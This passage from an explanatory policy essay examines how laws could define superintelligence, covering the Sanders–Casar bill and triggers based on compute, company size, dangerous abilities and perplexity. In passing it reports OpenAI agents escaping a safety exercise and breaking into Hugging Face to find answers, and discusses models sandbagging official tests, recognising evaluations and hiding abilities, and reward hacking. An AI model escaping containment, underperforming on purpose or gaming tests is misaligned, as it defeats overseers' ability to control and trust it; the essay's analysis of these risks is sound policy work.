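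The clause on systems that someone can "easily" modify would make the test even stricter. Changing only the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Without the clause, a company could sell a model with a few helpful settings turned off and cite the lower score. The clause would also make the company responsible for improvements its customers could easily make, including ones nobody had thought of when the model went on sale. The clause does not appear in the September 23 press release or in Stan's description.

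### Fair notice

Under the US Constitution, a court can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or prosecutors can apply it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. The court objected largely because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done.

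The main definition in the Sanders–Casar bill would probably survive that objection better than the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. Jurors can look at evidence of how an actual model compares with people, even if they disagree about what counts as most domains. To decide whether a trait could lead to superintelligence, they would have to imagine several generations of future research. Listing six traits helps only if the list is complete. Otherwise a prosecutor could add almost anything, since faster chips or better data could also lead to superintelligence.

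Reason also objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who has read that experts disagree about whether a model is superintelligent knows there is a risk that it is. A vaguer definition will lead to more such disagreements, which may make it easier to argue that someone who kept working was reckless.

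### Who certifies, and by what test

The new department would review models with a board of scientific advisers. In a criminal trial, though, a jury would have to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. If the department had not yet published an official test, each side could present its own. Two honest experts could report very different scores for the same model if they ran ARC-AGI-3 in different setups.

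People can disagree about whether a company has met even a numerical threshold. Anthropic has promised additional precautions when AI "dramatically" accelerates its progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when general progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' study of the company as showing that it already had, but METR's estimates ranged from well below a doubling to well above it.

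The bill sets no numerical threshold for "greatly accelerate." The dispute about Anthropic arose even with unusual access to the company and no threat of prison. In a prosecution, the company would have a strong incentive to defend the lowest estimate.

### Covering too much or too little

Casar has emphasised that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. But some versions of the definition could cover useful systems that pose little danger. For example, a medical model that matched doctors across a broad range of specialities might qualify as superintelligent under the early summary, even if it could do nothing outside medicine. Several of the precursor traits are also broad, such as the capacity to deceive humans, which a chatbot has to some degree if it can bluff at poker.

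The trait about AI research could cover tools that are several years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Because the bill also forbids possessing and funding such systems, it could apply to businesses and investors that do no AI research.

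The main definition, which requires a system to exceed people across most domains, can also miss dangerous systems. It would not cover a model that is better than any human at strategy and persuasion but below average in most other domains, so prosecutors would have to prove that the model could disempower humanity or had one of the listed traits. A company could also build several models that exceed people in most domains only when taken together. If the law treats each model as a separate system, each could fall outside the definition.

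### Acting before the danger exists

A developer learns what a model can do mainly by training and then testing it. If the law applies only once a system is superintelligent, the first violation creates the system the law was supposed to prevent. Deleting the model might be a good remedy, but it would be much less reliable if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

The sponsors cited a safety exercise that went wrong. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from the exercise and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to their assignment. The agents were dangerous even though they were not superintelligent under most of the definitions above.

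The bill addresses this problem with its precursor list, which would ban systems for abilities that might help to produce superintelligence, before superintelligence itself exists. As a result, it covers many more systems, including some already on sale. The requirement to submit plans before development would also let the department intervene early, though a plan can only predict what a model will be able to do.

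The bills may also differ on models that a company never releases. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill forbids deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research. The Sanders–Casar bill covers development, possession and internal deployment, so it would apply to unreleased models too. This is an advantage because the labs' strongest models are usually unavailable to the public.

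The rule would be hard to enforce inside a company. According to the sponsors' September 3 press release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. A department that depended on the company's reports would have found out even later. Inspectors would need direct access to training runs and internal tests, and would have to know which models existed.

### Reasons to hide or redefine ability

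Claims like Brockman's about an "AGI era" help a company attract customers and investors. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, a prosecutor could quote those claims in court. OpenAI's lawyers would then presumably prefer a very demanding definition of human-level performance.

Companies currently volunteer some of the information that regulators need. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to CityNews, this means Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic encouraged its competitors to share similar figures. If a high figure were evidence of a crime, companies might stop publishing such figures or change how they measure the work to lower them.

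CityNews found that some leading companies count any AI feedback on model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work. Reason reports that the bill uses the term once without defining it. A company could therefore deny practising recursive self-improvement by choosing the narrower meaning.

A company could also make a model look weaker by testing it with little computing time or the wrong software, or by training it to do badly on official tests. The clause on easy modification would help against the first two methods, since the department could judge a model by the best result testers can get with modest effort. Rewards for whistleblowers and penalties for misleading the department would help against training a model to do badly, though the available descriptions of the bill focus on penalties for building or deploying forbidden systems.

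### Replies to these objections

Many criminal laws use standards that are matters of degree. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, but courts read this as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this was too vague for a criminal law. Even in *Johnson*, the Court accepted that a law can usually apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody has actually done. A law against superintelligence could therefore survive a vagueness challenge without specifying how many tasks count as "most".

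This is a good answer to the claim that every vague definition is unconstitutional, but a weaker defence of this particular definition. Businesses can learn what counts as an unreasonable restraint of trade from more than a century of court decisions. Developers have no earlier cases on superintelligence to guide them, and a developer could face prison in the first such case.

Congress could leave the details to an agency. It already lets the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish a list of tasks, name the comparison group, fix the test conditions and set a passing score. A developer who was unsure could ask for a ruling before training a larger model. Congress would need to give the department this power explicitly, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*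 (2024) courts no longer automatically accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

Such rules would solve much of the notice problem, but some of the other problems would remain. A test of general ability only samples what a model can do, so it is less exact than a drug law, which forbids molecules that a chemist can identify precisely. The rules could also go out of date quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months, which is less time than many agencies take to finish writing a rule.

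Supporters can also argue that a ban has to define what it bans, and that no perfect definition is available. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone who believes that would reasonably prefer outlawing some harmless systems to leaving a dangerous one legal. This is a reason to make the ban broad, but not to leave it unclear, because a law can set a low threshold and still specify it precisely.

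The name could also refer to a particular activity instead of a comparison with people. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, according to Reason. On a press call reported by Common Dreams, he had described the original bill as targeting AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, which is close to the description in AISI's primer. Today's labs would probably comply with a ban worded that way, because people still supervise the work. A lab might keep complying by having one employee approve every step. The existing phrase, "automate or greatly accelerate", is too broad and probably covers the leading labs already.

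A narrower bill would need something between the two, such as a limit on how much of a research project AI may carry out without a person checking the results. Inspectors could check that limit against a lab's records more easily than they could determine whether a model exceeds people in most domains. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred what its chief executive called "a more measured approach".

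### "Super intelligence" in government documents

On September 22, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His reason, as quoted by Common Dreams, was that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He also promised to "only encourage superintelligence".

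Only Congress can change the wording of a statute, so Section 1535 still refers to artificial intelligence despite the instruction. A law that defines superintelligence would also keep its own definition, whatever the president calls ordinary AI systems.

The change could cause more trouble in regulations, contracts and official guidance, which often leave terms undefined. An agency's plan to buy "super intelligence" might refer to ordinary office software or to a system that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and years of official use could make that meaning harder to establish. Congress can avoid the problem by defining the term in each law, as both bills do. The change would also turn "artificial superintelligence" into "super superintelligence", so agencies would need to exempt that phrase.

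## Criteria that regulators use instead of AGI

The laws that put duties on AI developers avoid the word AGI. In the EU, California and New York, the main trigger is the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model, and the American laws also consider the developer's size. AI companies have proposed other triggers, such as particular dangerous abilities or a score for how well a model predicts text. Each has a different weakness:

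| Trigger | Can a regulator check it in advance? | Easiest way to evade it | How fast it dates | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Train more efficiently | Within a few years | Weak |
| Company size | Yes, from the accounts | Stay small | Slowly for the leading labs | Indirect |
| Dangerous abilities | Only partly, since tests need a working model | Test the model badly | Slowly | Direct |
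| Perplexity | Yes, during the first stage of training | Put more effort into later stages | Slowly for the first stage only | Disputed |

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition does not compare the model with people. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train.

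The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold because of their abilities or number of users.

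California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same compute threshold. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some cheaper models that learn from a frontier model's outputs, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

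Compute is attractive to regulators because a lab has to reserve chips for months, so it knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before the run starts. An inspector can check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that rate, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice the EU's threshold.

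The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *g* every year. The model drops below a legal threshold *L* after

*t* = log(4 × 10²⁶ / *L*) / log *g* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Falls below 10²⁶ after | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
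|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 40 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 19 months |

Efficiency gains can bring a model under the threshold without making it less dangerous. Making the threshold ten times stricter delays this by about two years if efficiency triples annually, and by one year if it rises tenfold annually.

Some of the most capable models are already below the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected them to improve faster as AI did more of the research. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained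 even one model above the threshold, but the law requires it to publish a report at release only for models that are themselves above it.

A threshold on training compute also does not account for what happens after training. A model given an hour to reason can solve problems that it would fail if given only a minute, although its training compute is the same.

### Company size

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover many models far behind the frontier. Its sponsors responded by adding a second condition, that training had cost at least $100 million.

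In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law instead cover large AI developers, identified by something like annual spending on AI research or computing power. Their main reason is that the danger does not come from a single model, since a modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on how much computing power it uses when it runs.

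Some risks also come from how a company operates. A rival could steal a training method before any model uses it, or an employee could sabotage a system that the lab relies on for safety. A law based on the properties of models may not cover these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking and insurance, where US regulators supervise whole companies because their products change quickly. They counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, few enough to supervise closely.

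Company size is easy to check from accounts and hard for a leading lab to hide. Using it as a trigger also lets a regulator examine models that the lab never releases. But size is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's work is, and more efficient training eventually undermines this trigger too. If the cost of training a given model falls to a third every year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $12 million in four years. The big labs would still be under supervision, but a start-up could build the same model without reaching any plausible size threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules should still apply to models and their uses.

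Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 combines the two approaches. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab that sells nothing. Under SB 53, such a lab would escape the heaviest duties however advanced its models were. McCandlish expected the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders cannot confirm that belief while other labs keep their figures secret.

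### Particular dangerous abilities

A law could instead apply when a model is able to do something specific and dangerous. AI companies already have internal rules of this kind. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is about "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

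| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cyberattack | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
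| AI research | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The White Box, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cyberattack and for biology and chemistry, but none Critical.

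SB 53 gives such thresholds some legal force. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for ignoring its own plan. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so a cautious developer may take on more duties than a careless one.

Thresholds based on a model's abilities track danger better than those based on compute or company size. They apply equally to cheap and expensive models, and they go out of date slowly, because helping an amateur make a pathogen will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now. But abilities are hard to measure, because testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon and so rely on exam questions and harmless laboratory work. Testers also cannot start until the lab has trained the model.

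The result also depends on how long testers let the model think. mtslive's *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's results were still improving at the largest thinking budget shown, and that a larger one would probably have brought it level with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has asked which budget safety tests should use if ability keeps rising with it. A regulator could set the budget at what a serious attacker could afford, instead of letting the lab decide.

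Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Researchers writing in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended, with 36 tests of ability. They found that newer models were increasingly good at distinguishing the two, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability, although the finding does not show that any model did so.

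To track automated AI research, regulators would also need to see unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration METR measured became clear only with data on internal models. OpenAI wants the law to require labs to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development. Its own indicators include how much its researchers spend on AI agents and how much computing power they would give up to keep those agents.

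### A waiting period between models

In November 2026, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would require a lab with a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents this delay as part of a minimum for effective legislation, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training.

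A waiting period would be most useful if AI research became very fast. If a lab had to wait 90 days before using each model to help build its successor, it could produce at most four generations a year, even if AI could do the research for each one in an afternoon. With a 60-day wait, the limit would be six. The delay would give people time to test each model before it influenced the next, and regulators would not have to set a numerical limit on how intelligent a model may become.

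It would still require a definition of "much stronger". A lab could split one large improvement into ten small ones and argue that none qualified. It could also use the new model for work it called safety research, even if the results made later models more capable.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, which covers every model that advances the frontier but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay its next major training run by at least six weeks, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when the run begins. These are good objections to a voluntary pause, but a law could answer many of them by giving inspectors access to the lab's computing records.

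### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another trigger in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). He argues that labs should track how well their models predict text they have not seen, and should agree on limits based partly on that score. Labs would measure this after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, and before reinforcement learning.

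A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average error over *N* tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1 / *N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*).

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

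OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a private sample of its own code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a score of around 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it accounts for better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a lab train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model falls further below a compute limit but stays just as close to a perplexity limit. Labs can also estimate perplexity before a large run by training smaller models and extending the trend, as OpenAI did to predict GPT-4's final loss.

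The score has been improving much faster lately. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

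The acceleration may have a more ordinary cause than AI improving itself. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Some of the apparent change could also be measurement error, since the test sample is small.

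The main objection to a perplexity limit is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. In a reply on December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer compared the scores with an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
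|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at length before it answers, neither of which lowers the perplexity of the underlying model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index results came from tests with different settings, but those settings can't easily explain a 22-point difference between models with nearly the same loss.

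Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same pattern holds for the leading labs, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because a lab that could not improve pretraining would put more money and talent into the later stages.

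Kaplan worries that this shift would also make models less safe. A badly designed reward in reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models behaved somewhat better than its smaller ones, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that bigger pretraining runs are safer, since the larger models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested.

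Comparing labs would also be difficult. They use different test data, and a company that trains mostly on code will do better on a sample of code than one that trains mostly on conversation. They also split text into tokens differently, which affects log-perplexity. If two models predict a file with the same total error of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0.

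Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the same test sample and both companies already split text the same way. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring error per byte would allow comparisons between labs that split text differently, but they would still need a common sample. It would have to stay secret from the people training the models, or they could improve their scores by training on similar text.

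According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki's own essay acknowledges several of these weaknesses. Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable, so progress will appear to slow as models approach that minimum, even though each small improvement may then bring a larger gain in ability. If so, equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

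Pachocki did not propose a number or a date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Labs would stop at the limit until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the method now used, reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify how anyone would measure that milestone or who would verify it.

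Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors inside the labs. He also wants a delay before labs use a frontier model to develop its successor. These measures would be harder to evade than a single score, but they would leave more room for argument about whether a company had complied.

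### Do regulators still need a definition of AGI?

For many purposes, regulators do not need a definition of AGI. A government can require a lab to protect its models from theft, report accidents or test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, all without deciding whether any model is AGI. Limiting rules to AGI could even make them less effective, because they would not cover a narrow but dangerous biology model.

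Regulators again compare AI with people when they address automated AI research. OpenAI's thresholds refer to a mid-career engineer and a superhuman scientist, so applying them requires deciding how good such people are and what their work includes. This is much easier than defining AGI because it covers one occupation instead of most human tasks. Even so, Anthropic and outside observers have disagreed about whether AI has already doubled the company's rate of progress.

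Whoever sets a compute or perplexity threshold must still decide which abilities are too dangerous to allow, which is the hardest part. Without a view on that, nobody can explain why a limit should be 0.70 instead of 0.75. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem by defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so a model could fall below it without becoming any safer.

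Other policies depend on the breadth of AI's abilities, which none of these triggers measures well. Examples include a permanent ban on superintelligence, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, and a law that would pay people an income once machines could do most jobs. Legislators could tie the payments to unemployment or wages, which statisticians already measure, but those figures can lag years behind what AI can do. To start the payments earlier, legislators would have to decide which jobs count, how well a machine must do them and how many are "most".
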